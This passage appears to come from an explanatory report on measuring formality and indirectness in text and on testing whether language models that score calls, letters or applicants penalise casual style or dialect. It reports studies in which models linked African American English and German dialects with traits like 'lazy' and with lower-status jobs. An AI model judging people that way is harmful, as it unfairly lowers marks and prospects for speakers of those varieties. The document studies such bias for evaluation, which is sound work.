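Some researchers use the variety of a text's vocabulary as a stand-in for formality, usually calculated as the measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD). A program reads through the text and divides the number of different words by the total so far. This ratio falls as words recur. When it reaches a set threshold, the program starts a new segment, and the final score is essentially the average segment length. *Towards Dataset-scale and Feature-oriented Evaluation of Text Summarization in Large Language Model* (2024) uses MTLD to sort summaries into four bands from "Informal" to "Very Formal", and warns that it can be inaccurate on very short ones. *ChatGPT vs Human-authored Text* (2023) uses it alongside the F-measure to judge how formal ChatGPT's writing is. Neither of the two apologies repeats a word, so the program would never complete a segment. Even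 on long texts, MTLD is only loosely linked to formality, because a writer can use a wide range of slang.

A multi-feature index combines several signs of formality, so no single word has much influence on the score in a text of reasonable length. In English, common signs include the share of Latinate words (such as "assist" and "obtain" rather than "help" and "get"), average word length and the number of contractions. The researcher calculates how many standard deviations the text lies above or below the average of a reference collection on each feature, reverses the sign for informal features such as contractions, and averages the results. The topic still has much influence, because a complaint about a broadband installation will contain longer words than a complaint about a wet shed, however chatty the customer is. An index is therefore safer for comparing two versions of one message than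 for ranking messages from different people.

The choice of features and weights is also somewhat arbitrary. The linguist Douglas Biber (1988) instead used factor analysis, a technique that finds groups of features that rise and fall together in the data. In his English texts, the strongest pattern ran from involved conversation, with many pronouns and common verbs, to informational prose, with many nouns and prepositions. Heylighen and Dewaele point out that their F-measure puts part of the same material in the same order with much less work, which is a fair defence of it for long texts.

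Genre is a cruder measure of formality. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had language models make choices while writing for different purposes. They classed news articles and school essays as formal, and Reddit posts and video scripts as informal. They note that naming a task fixes the audience and the point of view along with the register. If a model behaves differently in an essay and a Reddit post, register is only one possible reason.

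### Classifiers trained on labelled sentences

Researchers need a measure other than word-class averages for single sentences. *Inter-rater Agreement on Sentence Formality* (2011) notes that the F-measure becomes less reliable below the level of a whole document, and collects people's judgements of individual sentences as a basis for an automatic scorer. Developers train a classifier on thousands of sentences that people have labelled or rated in this way, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. Given a new sentence, the classifier typically returns a probability that the sentence is formal. A probability of 0.95 means that the classifier is confident the sentence is formal, not that the sentence is extremely formal, so the gap between two probabilities is a poor guide to how much a rewrite has changed the register.

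*In What Languages are Generative Language Models the Most Formal?* (Ersoy, Vizcarra et al., 2023) lists the main formality datasets. Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus pairs informal English sentences with formal rewrites. XFORMAL does the same for Brazilian Portuguese, French and Italian, and InFormal has about 4,000 samples in Hindi, Bengali, Kannada and Telugu.

A classifier can only be as good as the labels, and people draw the line in different places. Ersoy and colleagues had proficient speakers label text in five languages, and had to write separate rules for each:

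- In English, signs of informality include contractions and colloquial phrases, but also misspellings, unsuitable expressions and personal opinions.
- In Arabic, one dialect word makes a text informal. "Where is the closest mosque?" is formal in the standard language and informal if the speaker uses the Egyptian word for "where".
- In French, the everyday neutral register counts as informal, together with the language of friends and family.
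- In Spanish and Bengali, much depends on which word for "you" the speaker chooses.

These rules are reasonable for describing how people write, but they cause problems in a test of style penalties because the English labels combine informality with error and the Arabic ones combine it with dialect. The rules also differ between languages, so a finding that a model penalises informality more in Arabic than in French might only reflect how each set of labellers separated formal from informal text.

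Sentence-level formality labels can also be used to score longer texts. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu et al., 2023) compares reference letters that language models wrote for men and for women, and measures each letter's formality as the percentage of its sentences labelled formal. This percentage is easy to interpret but doesn't reflect how formal each sentence is. A letter of ten mildly formal sentences scores 100 percent, while a letter with nine very formal sentences and one informal one scores 90 percent.

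### Language models as raters

The simplest way to measure formality is now often to ask a language model. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, altered a model's internal activity to make its writing more or less formal. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, score over a thousand sentence completions in nine languages from 0 ("very informal, casual, slang, colloquial") to 1 ("very formal, professional, academic"). To check the scores, a fluent speaker of each of four languages rated 30 completions. The table gives the correlations between the speakers' ratings and the model's scores, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship.

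| Language | GPT-4o-mini and a human rater | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| German | 0.80 | Not reported |
| Hebrew | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.37 | Not reported |

Kialy and colleagues argue that this puts the model within the range of disagreement among people, and cite earlier work in which human raters correlated at about 0.5 to 0.7. Their argument is convincing for English and German, but in Hebrew the model agreed with a person noticeably less than two people agreed with each other, and the Russian figure is below the range in the earlier work. The samples are also small. With 30 texts, the 95 percent confidence interval for Russian runs from about 0.01 to 0.64, so the true agreement could be fairly high or close to zero.

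The model's scoring errors matter less when a researcher compares large groups of texts than when they compare two texts. In every language the model's average score was within 0.10 of the human average, so errors on individual texts should largely cancel out across hundreds of formal and informal completions. They don't cancel out when a researcher checks whether one rewrite is less formal than the original. When Kialy and colleagues reworded the rating instructions, 89 percent of the scores moved by less than 0.20, but two professional apologies may well differ by less than that. Their texts also ranged from explanatory prose to heavy slang, and raters agree more easily on such large contrasts than on fine ones.

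Newer models may match human ratings more closely, but researchers would still have to check each language. Kialy and colleagues warn that a model may apply Western ideas of formality to languages such as Amharic and Thai, for which they had no human ratings. Using the same model to rate the formality of answers and mark their quality adds another risk. If the model rates any clumsy sentence as informal, the two scores will be related even if register has no effect on the marks.

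### Hedge lists and politeness classifiers

The simplest measure of indirectness is the number of hedges in a text divided by its number of words. A program finds the hedges by searching for expressions on a fixed list, such as those in the job interview benchmark's four types of hedge. The method takes little computation and anyone can repeat it, but it also counts listed expressions that aren't being used as hedges. For example, it would count two hedges in "What sort of box could hold it?" because the benchmark lists "sort of" and "could", although neither softens the question.

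Politeness classifiers work like formality classifiers but are trained on politeness ratings. The best-known collection, the Stanford Politeness Corpus, consists of requests between Wikipedia editors and between users of the Stack Exchange question sites, rated by people living in the United States. A classifier trained on it reflects what those raters found polite in that setting. Blum-Kulka found that the most indirect requests are not the most polite, so the classifier's scores cannot be used to measure indirectness.

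### Scoring an email by its markers

Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, use a more detailed count to score how "high-context" an email is. They studied Japanese and American employees who wrote to a supervisor with and without AI drafts. A coder counts eight markers of indirectness, including hedging words, understatement, rhetorical questions and refusals that never say no. The coder also counts twelve markers that soften an imposition, such as apologies, thanks, polite request forms and offers that make it easy to decline. Each of the two counts is converted to a rate per 100 words, and the score is the sum of the two rates.

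Here is an invented email of exactly 50 words:

> Hi Priya, I hope this email finds you well. I sincerely apologise for the short notice. The sales figures might be late, and I need approximately two more days. Would it be possible to move Friday's meeting? Please let me know at your convenience. Thank you for your help. Tom

| Expression | Marker | Component |
|---|---|---|
| "I hope this email finds you well" | Ritual phrase | Softening an imposition |
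| "sincerely" | Intensifier | Softening an imposition |
| "apologise for the short notice" | Apology | Softening an imposition |
| "might" | Modal hedge | Indirectness |
| "approximately" | Approximator | Indirectness |
| "Would it be possible to" | Polite request form | Softening an imposition |
| "at your convenience" | Temporal softener | Softening an imposition |
| "Thank you for your help" | Gratitude | Softening an imposition |

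Tom's 50-word email has two markers of indirectness, or 4 per 100 words, and six softeners, or 12 per 100, so it scores 16. This is high compared with the drafts that three AI models wrote while Sakai and colleagues were choosing their materials, which averaged between 7 and 10 depending on the model. But the score depends on length, so adding 50 words of plain sales figures would lower it to 8, even though the request would be just as cautious.

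Sakai and colleagues drew most of the markers from earlier research. Claude, a model made by Anthropic, suggested others, and the team kept only the suggestions that two of the researchers agreed on. One bilingual coder did all the counting, working from English translations of the Japanese emails and checking them against the originals. Automated checks caught phrases that the coder had treated inconsistently, but without a second coder, nobody knows how much another person's counts would have differed. To test validity, two of the researchers judged which draft in each of three pairs was more high-context, without seeing the scores. Their judgments matched the scores every time, but the test was easy because the team had picked pairs with large differences in score.

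### What the combined score hides

The two components come from different theories, indirectness mainly from Hall's and the softening of impositions from Brown and Levinson's. Sakai and colleagues merged them because they tend to occur together and coders find them hard to tell apart. An employee who writes "Would it be possible to reconsider the timing?" is softening a request, and may also be avoiding the words "I disagree". The coder counts such an expression only once, under whichever marker fits best. The advantage of merging is that the total stays the same whichever component the coder picks.

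Very different emails can have the same combined score. A writer who apologises profusely and then asks outright may get 16, and so may one who never apologises and never quite asks. The speech act project's scale avoids this by leaving apologies out of its rating of directness. The distinction affects the email study's conclusion because, when people wrote without AI, the higher scores of the Japanese emails came mainly from intensifiers, polite request forms and apologies, which all belong to the softening component. The result is therefore better evidence of a difference in deference than in indirectness. Likewise, if a model evaluator gave lower marks to emails with high combined scores, a researcher could not tell whether apologies or hints had lowered the marks. Reporting the two rates separately, with a second coder to show how often people disagree about the boundary, would take little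 extra work.

Hedge lists and marker counts can also miss indirect speech. They detect expressions that often accompany it, but a speaker can be indirect without using any of them.

| Message | Typical marker words | What a reader understands |
|---|---|---|
| "My parcel was due on Monday." | None | A request to do something about it |
| "I think the courier has it, but it might be at the depot." | "I think", "might" | The writer does not know where the parcel is |
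| "I'm truly sorry to bother you. Trace my parcel today." | "truly", "sorry to bother you" | A direct order with an apology attached |

The first message is an off-record hint, and a word search finds nothing in it. A human coder using the email study's list could record it as an indirect speech act, if they noticed it. But a hint that carries the whole point of an email still adds only one to the count, the same as the word "approximately".

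In the second message the hedges are accurate. The same problem affects one of the study's examples, which treats "I need 15 more hours" as the direct equivalent of "I estimate approximately 15 additional hours will be needed". If the writer is unsure of the figure, the direct version overstates the writer's certainty. Counting hedges can't distinguish doubt from politeness, because the difference depends on what the writer knows. A test designer can avoid this problem by stating the facts in advance, for example by specifying that the speaker in both versions has checked the depot and knows the parcel is there.

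### An audit based on Grice's maxims

A judge that considers whether a reply answers the question could in principle notice a hint that contains no marker words. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) includes such a judge in an audit of how three language models answer about 376,000 questions from Reddit forums associated with seven countries. Among other things, the audit uses a language model to decide, with a separate yes or no for each, whether an answer follows Grice's four maxims: quality (seeming genuine and reliable), quantity (giving enough information without padding), relation (addressing the question) and manner (being readable, brief and well organised).

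Two people checked 150 of the judge's decisions on each maxim. They agreed with 94 and 92 percent of the decisions on quality, but only 51 and 73 percent on relation. Random guessing on a yes-or-no decision would be right half the time. Relation matters most for hints, because a hint often looks like a change of subject.

Pawar and colleagues limit their claims about the maxims to comparisons between models within one country. They reason that the maxims reflect Western norms, which favor directness and brevity more than some other communities' norms do. An indirect or elaborate answer that suits local readers may therefore count as a breach of manner, quantity or relation. If answers to the Indian questions break the maxims more often than answers to the American ones, the difference could come from the models, the standard or the questions, since the forums cover different topics. Within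 a country, all three models answer the same questions and are judged by the same standard.

The restriction removes the most misleading comparisons, but the bias remains. If a model answers questions from Korea in a more roundabout way that Korean readers prefer, it will still rank below a blunter model on manner, even when both answer the same questions. Using such a judge to measure indirectness in a test for style penalties would be circular, because the judge already penalizes indirectness.

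## How does a test tell a style penalty from noise?

When a model gives the informal version of a call a lower mark than the formal one, register may not be the cause. The model might give different marks to the same transcript if it is run twice, or the rewrite might have changed something besides register. Psychologists in Montreal faced a similar problem with human listeners in 1960, and many tests of language models still follow their design.

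### One speaker in two languages

Wallace Lambert and three colleagues wanted to compare how Montreal students reacted to English and to French. With different speakers for each language, any difference in the ratings could have come from the voices, so they had four bilingual men read the same philosophical passage once in each language. Soukup quotes their procedure in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*. The researchers played students these eight recordings and two by other men, and told them to expect ten voices. Linguists call this the matched-guise technique, because each speaker appears in two matching guises.

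*Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices* (Preston, 1963) describes how listeners rated each voice on six-point scales for traits such as intelligence and dependability. The researchers then subtracted the rating of each man's French guise from that of his English guise, so a score of +3 on intelligence meant that a listener had judged the same man three points more intelligent in English. Both English-speaking and French-speaking Canadians favoured the English guises.

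The guises did not match perfectly. Preston points out that people may use their voices differently when they switch languages. All four men also spoke middle-class English, but one spoke Parisian French and another a rural, lower-class Canadian variety, so some of the gap might have reflected attitudes to class.

Soukup doubts that researchers need to hide the repetition. In a trial run in Oman, a man recognised his aunt's voice and still rated her as much less educated in Baluchi, a minority language there, than in Arabic. With language models, the equivalent choice is whether to show the two versions separately or together. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) finds more bias when the model sees both versions at once. A company that scores calls one at a time should test the model that way, while a side-by-side test suits an employer who ranks applicants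 against each other.

### The same design with written dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) replaced the two recordings with two texts, one in African American English and one in standard American English. One text begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner begins "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, they asked twelve models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, what the writer was like or which job would suit the writer. These models are now old, so the study is most useful here for its method.

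For three of the older model families, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Each of 84 occupations also had a score, where zero means equal links to both dialects and a negative score means a stronger link to standard English. The average was −0.046 and the standard deviation was 0.053, so the jobs varied a good deal. Psychologist, professor and economist had the weakest links to African American English, and cook, soldier and guard had some of the strongest.

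Hofmann and colleagues ran the test with translated pairs, which give better control, and with texts that differed in meaning, which are more realistic because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things. Both methods gave similar results. The researchers also tried garbled text and other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and concluded that a general bias against dialect or unusual spelling could not adequately explain their findings.

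In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) took 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated the 350 texts into standard German, and a native speaker checked and corrected every translation. The researchers then presented each pair to ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, as the work of two writers. In one task, the model had to recommend one writer for a job such as psychiatrist and the other for a job such as farmworker.

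Each decision that fitted the stereotype counted as +1 and each decision against it as −1, so an average of 0.5 means that 75 decisions in 100 fitted the stereotype. On education, GPT-5 Mini averaged 0.91, or about 95 in 100. This shows that the preference was consistent but gives little idea of its strength. The model had to give each writer one of the jobs, so even a slight preference would produce a score of 1 if it decided every case. The score therefore can't be used to work out how many points a dialect writer would lose when marked alone.

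To test whether the models were only reacting to apparent mistakes, Bui and colleagues also garbled the standard texts, giving each word a 50 percent chance of a misspelling, deletion or similar change. In the adjective task, the models showed more bias against dialect than against the garbled text on every trait except friendliness, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. The bias could also come from any polish that GPT-4o added to the standard texts, which were all corrected machine translations, while the dialect texts were all originals.

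Neither study measures a penalty for informal register. A Bavarian encyclopedia article can be quite formal.

### From a real call to a pair of scores

Suppose a company wants to know whether its scoring model penalises casual apologies. A researcher first chooses real calls, including some near the pass mark. If every agent in the sample did an excellent job, they may all pass however they phrase their apologies, and the test could miss a penalty that matters to borderline agents.

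The next step is to rewrite one feature, in this case the wording of the apologies. A fixed list of replacements gives the researcher control, but Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) found in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* that word lists often produce clumsy or overly simple text. They had a language model write up to 16 versions of each text, then used software to discard the poor ones before people checked the rest.

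Fryer and colleagues removed references to religion or sexuality from online comments. They asked raters whether each rewrite was fluent, whether the reference was gone, whether the rewrite deserved the same label as the original, and how close it was in meaning on a scale from 0 to 4. They accepted a score of 2, which allows small additions and deletions. A style test should be stricter, since deleting "I've sent your refund" from a call could rightly change the mark. The question about labels is especially useful because a rater with the company's scorecard could reject a pair in which one version promises a solution and the other only an attempt.

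In the call-centre audit, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet check that each rewrite kept the original meaning, and they retried failed rewrites up to three times. A model can check thousands of transcripts cheaply, but people should still review a sample, because a checker that misses small changes in meaning will let unfair pairs through.

The researcher then scores each version in a fresh conversation with the same prompt. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) treats such a test like any other software test. The tester records the model version, any earlier conversation and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The tester also states in advance what result would count as a failure, so that no one can decide afterwards that an unwelcome gap in scores is too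 small to matter.

The test should use the same prompt that the company uses. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), a study of gender bias, changing only the prompt's framing altered the models' choice of pronoun in roughly half of the test cases. A prompt that mentions fairness or tone could similarly change how a model treats casual speech.

### Three ways to compare the scores

Let N be the number of pairs. For pair i, let Fᵢ be the score of the formal version and Iᵢ the score of the informal one.

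- Flip rate = (pairs in which the yes-or-no judgement changes) / N
- Mean absolute score difference = (1/N) × Σ |Iᵢ − Fᵢ|
- Signed mean difference = (1/N) × Σ (Iᵢ − Fᵢ)

Σ means the sum over all the pairs, and the vertical bars mean that a fall of six points and a rise of six points both count as six. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues use the first two measures, neither of which shows whether the informal version scored higher or lower. The signed mean difference does, and it works like Lambert's subtraction of one guise from the other. A negative result means informal versions scored lower on average.

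The example below compares two invented models on 100 pairs. When a judgement flips, its score changes by ten points, and the other scores stay the same.

| Result of making the call informal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that worsen | 4 | 8 |
| Judgements that improve | 4 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 8% | 8% |
| Mean absolute score difference | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Signed mean difference | 0 | −0.8 points |
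| Net change in calls that pass | 0 | −8 |

The models have the same flip rate and absolute difference, but only Model B has a net penalty. Model B's result is unlikely to be due to chance. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, all eight would worsen only once in 256 tries, or (½)⁸. A split of six worse and two better would be much weaker evidence, since at least six of eight would worsen about 14 percent of the time by chance. The researcher would then need more pairs.

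Model A may still be unfair. It might lower scores for casual apologies in complaints and raise them in friendly sales calls, which would disadvantage an agent who handles only complaints. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which models gave ratings that leaned in opposite directions and the overall bias score hid this. To avoid this problem, researchers can report worsened and improved judgements separately for each type of call.

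### How much would change anyway?

A model that does not react to style can still have a flip rate of 8 percent. Suppose 80 of the 100 calls are clear-cut, so the model always gives them the same judgement. The other 20 are borderline, and the model passes each of them in 70 percent of runs. Two runs on the same borderline call disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42, so scoring all 100 unchanged transcripts twice would produce about 8.4 flips.

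The mean absolute difference has the same weakness, because random changes never cancel out. If a model's repeated scores for one transcript follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, two of them will differ by 3.4 points on average. In the signed mean, random rises and falls tend to cancel over many pairs. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines bias by expected scores. A fair judge's scores may vary from run to run, but their average should stay the same when a rewrite changes only the surface of a text.

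The first control is therefore to score each unchanged transcript several times and count how often the verdict changes. The side-by-side dialect study ran every text five times and took the majority verdict, which makes the results more stable but can hide a penalty. If a call passes in 90 percent of runs when formal and 60 percent when casual, the majority verdict will usually be a pass for both, but comparing the pass rates would show the drop.

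Setting the temperature to zero makes repeated runs nearly identical, but the model may still react to trivial changes in wording. Researchers can measure that reaction with a neutral paraphrase, which changes the wording but keeps the register. For example, they could replace "I apologize for the inconvenience" with "Please accept my apologies for the inconvenience". Suppose that, averaged over many calls, the originals score 84, the neutral paraphrases 81 and the casual versions 78. The casual versions score six points below the originals, but rewording alone lowers the score by three, so the best estimate of the style penalty is three points.

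Rewriters also make unrequested changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this in tests of reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to change only the opening. It also corrected the typos, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the opening vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the score remained −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that it has no effect.

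Reber and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. As they added more typos, the false effect of the vowel grew when they compared the original with a single rewrite, but stayed near zero when they compared the two rewrites. In a register test, the researcher would rewrite a formal call as casual, rewrite the result as formal again, and compare the casual rewrite with the new formal one.

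The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions. That is plausible for opening vowels but doubtful for register. A model asked for casual text may shorten sentences and drop apostrophes, and may do the opposite when asked for formal text. Those changes would not cancel out, and a neutral paraphrase that stays formal would not reveal them, so the researcher has to check for them directly.

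### Length, fluency and the choice of rewriter

"Sorry about that" is half as long as "I apologize for the inconvenience caused", so a model that favours longer replies will mark the casual one down for its length. The researcher can separate the effect of length from that of register by adding a short formal apology ("My apologies") and a longer casual one ("Sorry about all the hassle with this"). If the casual version scores worse at both lengths, length alone doesn't explain the difference.

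Matching the lengths can hide part of the penalty, though. Casual replies may tend to be shorter, and an agent who speaks casually would then lose marks for both register and length. Pairs with matched lengths isolate the effect of register, while pairs with natural lengths come closer to what the agent would actually lose. It makes sense to run both, much as Hofmann and colleagues used both matched and unmatched texts.

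Fluency needs a similar check, because a casual version that no agent would ever say could lose marks for its awkwardness. People should rate how natural each version sounds without knowing which one is the rewrite.

Preston's follow-up to the Montreal experiment is a good argument for using several rewriters. In it, 172 students listened to eight bilingual speakers, paired so that both were the same sex and spoke the same kind of French. In nearly every group, significant differences between the two speakers in a pair were almost twice as common as significant differences between the languages. The two speakers also got their higher ratings in different languages about as often as in the same one. With only one speaker from each pair, the experiment could have reached quite different conclusions.

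A single rewriting model tends to reuse the same phrases. If it writes "Sorry about that" in all 100 calls, the test mostly measures the effect of that phrase. Using two or three models and a human writer, and reporting the results for each, would show whether a penalty extends to casual apologies in general.

### Formality can distort other bias tests

Register also affects tests that are not about style. In *Unmasking Style Sensitivity*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) wrote formal and informal versions of the items in CrowS-Pairs, a test of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype about a group. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference. Three people checked each rewrite. The researchers kept it if all three agreed that the meaning was unchanged, and otherwise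 had it corrected.

The table shows the original scores of four of the eight models, all now old, and how many points each change added or removed.

| Model | Original score | Informal rewrite | Formal rewrite | Adding "It's worth noting that:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 58.69 | −6.27 | −1.72 | +0.59 |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.24 | −8.33 | −2.98 | −1.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 67.51 | −7.58 | −7.75 | +0.26 |
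| Mistral-7B | 65.24 | −4.07 | −2.79 | +0.44 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that informal wording reduced the bias scores. But formal rewrites also lowered every model's average score, and for OPT-6.7B they lowered it slightly more than informal rewrites did. A change in formality can't easily explain that model's result, because making the text more formal and making it less formal both lowered the score. Something both rewrites share, such as the rewriter's habits, is a more likely cause. A neutral paraphrase would test this, but the added prefix does not, because it leaves the rest of the sentence intact. For GPT-2 and Llama-2-13B, scores fell much more after informal rewriting than after formal rewriting, which suggests that register has some effect of its own.

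A lower score does not prove that a model has become less prejudiced. Informal wording appeared to strengthen racial bias in OPT-6.7B when Zhao and colleagues used another measure.

These shifts matter whenever the texts in a bias test differ in register. If a researcher finds more gender bias in a model's responses to news articles than to chat messages, the topic, register or source of the texts could be responsible. In the study of answer formats, switching between multiple choice, rating scales and open answers often changed which of three small models looked more biased. A ranking of models by style penalty could change just as easily, so it should come with results for more than one register and answer format.

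## Do models that score customer-service calls react to style?

The call-centre audit by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues is a rare test of style penalties on real workplace conversations. The researchers rewrote agents' words to be more or less direct, polite or formal, and measured how often 18 language models changed their verdicts. They concluded that the models are fairly robust to style, and the rewrites did change verdicts only slightly more often than changing the agent's gender did. But the figures don't show whether casual or indirect agents get lower scores, and some of the rewrites are poor examples of the intended style.

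The researchers ran the test because they were concerned that models might overvalue "Western-style directness" and penalise the deferential speech common in other cultures. Their results neither confirm nor refute this.

### From a transcript to a verdict

The audit draws on 3,000 calls from 12 industries, including healthcare and financial technology. The average call lasted about 20 minutes and had 196 turns. Speech-recognition software transcribed the calls and got about one word in nine wrong.

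For each call, GPT-4o listed the turns where the agent's wording was formal, polite or direct. A language model then rewrote those turns, with instructions to change one feature and keep the meaning. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected about 5 percent of the style rewrites because the meaning had shifted, and human reviewers rejected another 1 to 2 percent.

Each of the 18 models then read one version of a call and answered a yes-or-no question about it, such as "Did the agent resolve the issue for the customer?" The model had to list its evidence before answering. It also wrote coaching notes, with one score out of 100 for the agent's strengths and another for how little the agent needed to improve.

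There were six questions, each worded five ways, for a total of 30. They asked whether the customer had a positive experience, and whether the agent avoided helping, resolved the problem, listened actively, matched the customer's tone, or read out personal details before the customer had given them.

Directness, politeness and formality are three of the audit's 13 dimensions. The others include the agent's gender and ethnicity, the customer's status, and feedback from earlier reviews. To add this feedback, the researchers put a note such as "Needs to improve empathy" above an unchanged transcript.

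### How often the verdicts changed

The table gives averages across the 18 models. The last row shows what happened when the models scored the same transcript again.

| What changed | Flip rate | Average change in the strengths score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier coaching notes | 16.44% | 18.50 points |
| Ethnicity, with language cues | 9.71% | 3.64 points |
| Directness | 7.63% | 2.97 points |
| Formality | 7.07% | 2.90 points |
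| Politeness | 6.93% | 4.09 points |
| Gender | 6.78% | 2.66 points |
| Nothing | 3.80% | 3.22 points |

The strengths scores are the best evidence for the researchers' conclusion. Changing an agent's directness or formality moved these scores slightly less than scoring the same call twice did, so there is no sign that either feature affected them on average. The verdicts are weaker evidence, because all three style changes flipped them nearly twice as often as scoring the same call again did.

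Mayilvaghanan and colleagues call this "unexpected robustness", since the flip rates are close to those for gender and far below the 16 percent for coaching notes. But by their own definition, a model confuses style with substance whenever its verdict changes while the meaning stays the same. They also argue that flip rates above the repeat-scoring baseline are fairness violations, and by that standard a rate of 7 percent is not low.

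Many of the flips may have occurred because the models react to almost any edit. Changing only the agent's name to suggest a different ethnicity produced a flip rate of 6.02 percent, which could reflect bias about names or this general sensitivity to edits. Without a neutral paraphrase as a control, we can't separate the effect of style from the effect of new wording in the style flip rates.

### Claude 4 Sonnet and the shorter calls

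Claude 4 Sonnet's flip rate for formality alone was 1.65 percent, barely above the 1.33 percent baseline from scoring the same calls again. To show that the flips are more than noise, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues compare that baseline with the model's 5.41 percent average over every dimension, including the coaching notes.

The researchers also ran eight of the models on 1,200 calls that a language model had invented. The table shows four of the eight. All of these models are now old, so the differences between the columns matter more than any one model's rank.

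| Model | Same real call scored again | Formality changed, real calls | Formality changed, synthetic calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00% | 13.16% | 12.17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.00% | 12.40% | 8.64% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.33% | 1.65% | 14.44% |
| GPT-5 mini (low reasoning effort) | 4.00% | 3.31% | 15.56% |

On the real calls, the results for Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini fit the claim that models are robust well. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict slightly less often when a call's formality was changed than when the call was left unchanged. Claude 3.5 Haiku always repeated its verdict on an unchanged call, so all of its flips came from the rewriting, though not necessarily from the change in formality. Of the four models, the two that were steadiest on the real calls were the least steady on the synthetic calls.

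Across all eight models, the flip rate on the synthetic calls was 10.94 percent for formality, 9.07 percent for directness and 6.42 percent for gender. Only coaching notes had a higher rate than formality. The researchers don't report how often scores change when the same call is scored again, so some of the flips could be noise, but there is no obvious reason noise would affect formality more than gender.

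The length of the calls may explain part of the difference. The synthetic calls averaged 36 turns, and the real ones averaged 196. In the real call that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues print as an example, GPT-4o marked two turns for a change of formality and four for a change of directness. If that is typical, the rewriting altered 1 or 2 percent of the turns in an average real call. An agent who speaks casually does so for the whole call and would give a model far more to react to. The rates from the real calls could therefore understate the effect of an agent's usual style.

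The rate for formality rose in the shorter calls but the rate for gender did not, although it should have if shorter calls simply made every edit more noticeable. This is what we would expect if the models ignored gender but reacted to formality once there was enough of it. The evidence is weak, though, because the two averages cover different sets of models and the synthetic calls differ from real ones in more than length.

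The samples also seem smaller than the figure of 3,000 calls suggests. The paper does not give the number of comparisons behind each rate, but many of the formality rates for real calls are exact multiples of 1/121, which suggests about 121 comparisons per model. Claude 4 Sonnet's 1.65 percent would then be two flips in 121, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 5.8 percent. This interval is too wide to show whether the model reacts to formality a little or not at all, but 14.44 percent lies well outside it.

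Claude 4 Sonnet decided which rewrites kept their meaning and then took the test itself. This may have made it more consistent on pairs it had already judged equivalent. But the effect can't have been large, because it also checked the synthetic pairs and still changed its verdict on many of them.

### Who gains and who loses?

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues write that models are less prone to "penalizing valid professional variations" in style. Their two measures can't support this claim because neither records whether a change helps or hurts the agent. If informal speech flipped 7 percent of the verdicts on an equally weighted scorecard, the audit wouldn't show whether agents lost seven points out of 100 on average, gained seven or broke even.

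The appendix does not show whether formal agents scored higher than informal ones. According to the paper, it contains results for each attribute, but its tables again give one figure for each dimension, this time for the synthetic calls, and the text does not mention which version scored lower.

The researchers had most of what they needed to work this out. Three people had independently answered each question about the original calls, and the majority answer counted as correct. A rewrite that keeps the meaning should normally have the same correct answer, so the researchers could have counted how many flips turned a right verdict into a wrong one. They would also have had to account for each question's wording, because a change from "yes" to "no" hurts the agent if the question is whether the agent resolved the problem, but helps if the question is whether the agent avoided assisting the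 customer.

Unlike the call-centre audit, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports which group the models scored lower. All 19 models rated texts in African American English lower for professional tone than texts in standard American English, with an average gap of −0.774. All 19 also rated the writers as less hireable, and this gap was statistically significant for 14 models. These results concern dialect, so they can't establish the direction of the gaps in the call-centre audit.

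### Which styles did the models see?

It is hard to tell which versions the style rates compare. The audit's table of attributes lists the conditions for directness as "Neutral; Original; Direct" and those for formality as "Neutral; Original; Formal". According to that table, the researchers didn't test an indirect or informal agent. But the appendix includes the prompts they used to create "overly direct", "completely indirect", "overly formal" and "informal" versions, and they print examples of all four.

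If the list is right, the audit provides little evidence about the penalties its authors worried about. If the prompts are right, the flip rate for formality may mix reactions to casual speech with reactions to lines few agents would say, such as "Greetings, I would be delighted to assist you". A model could leave a call's score unchanged for "Sorry about that" and still lower it for such a greeting.

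The printed rewrites raise further doubts. In one call, a customer wants a payment back, and the agent explains that only the recipient can return it. The table shows excerpts from two of the agent's turns.

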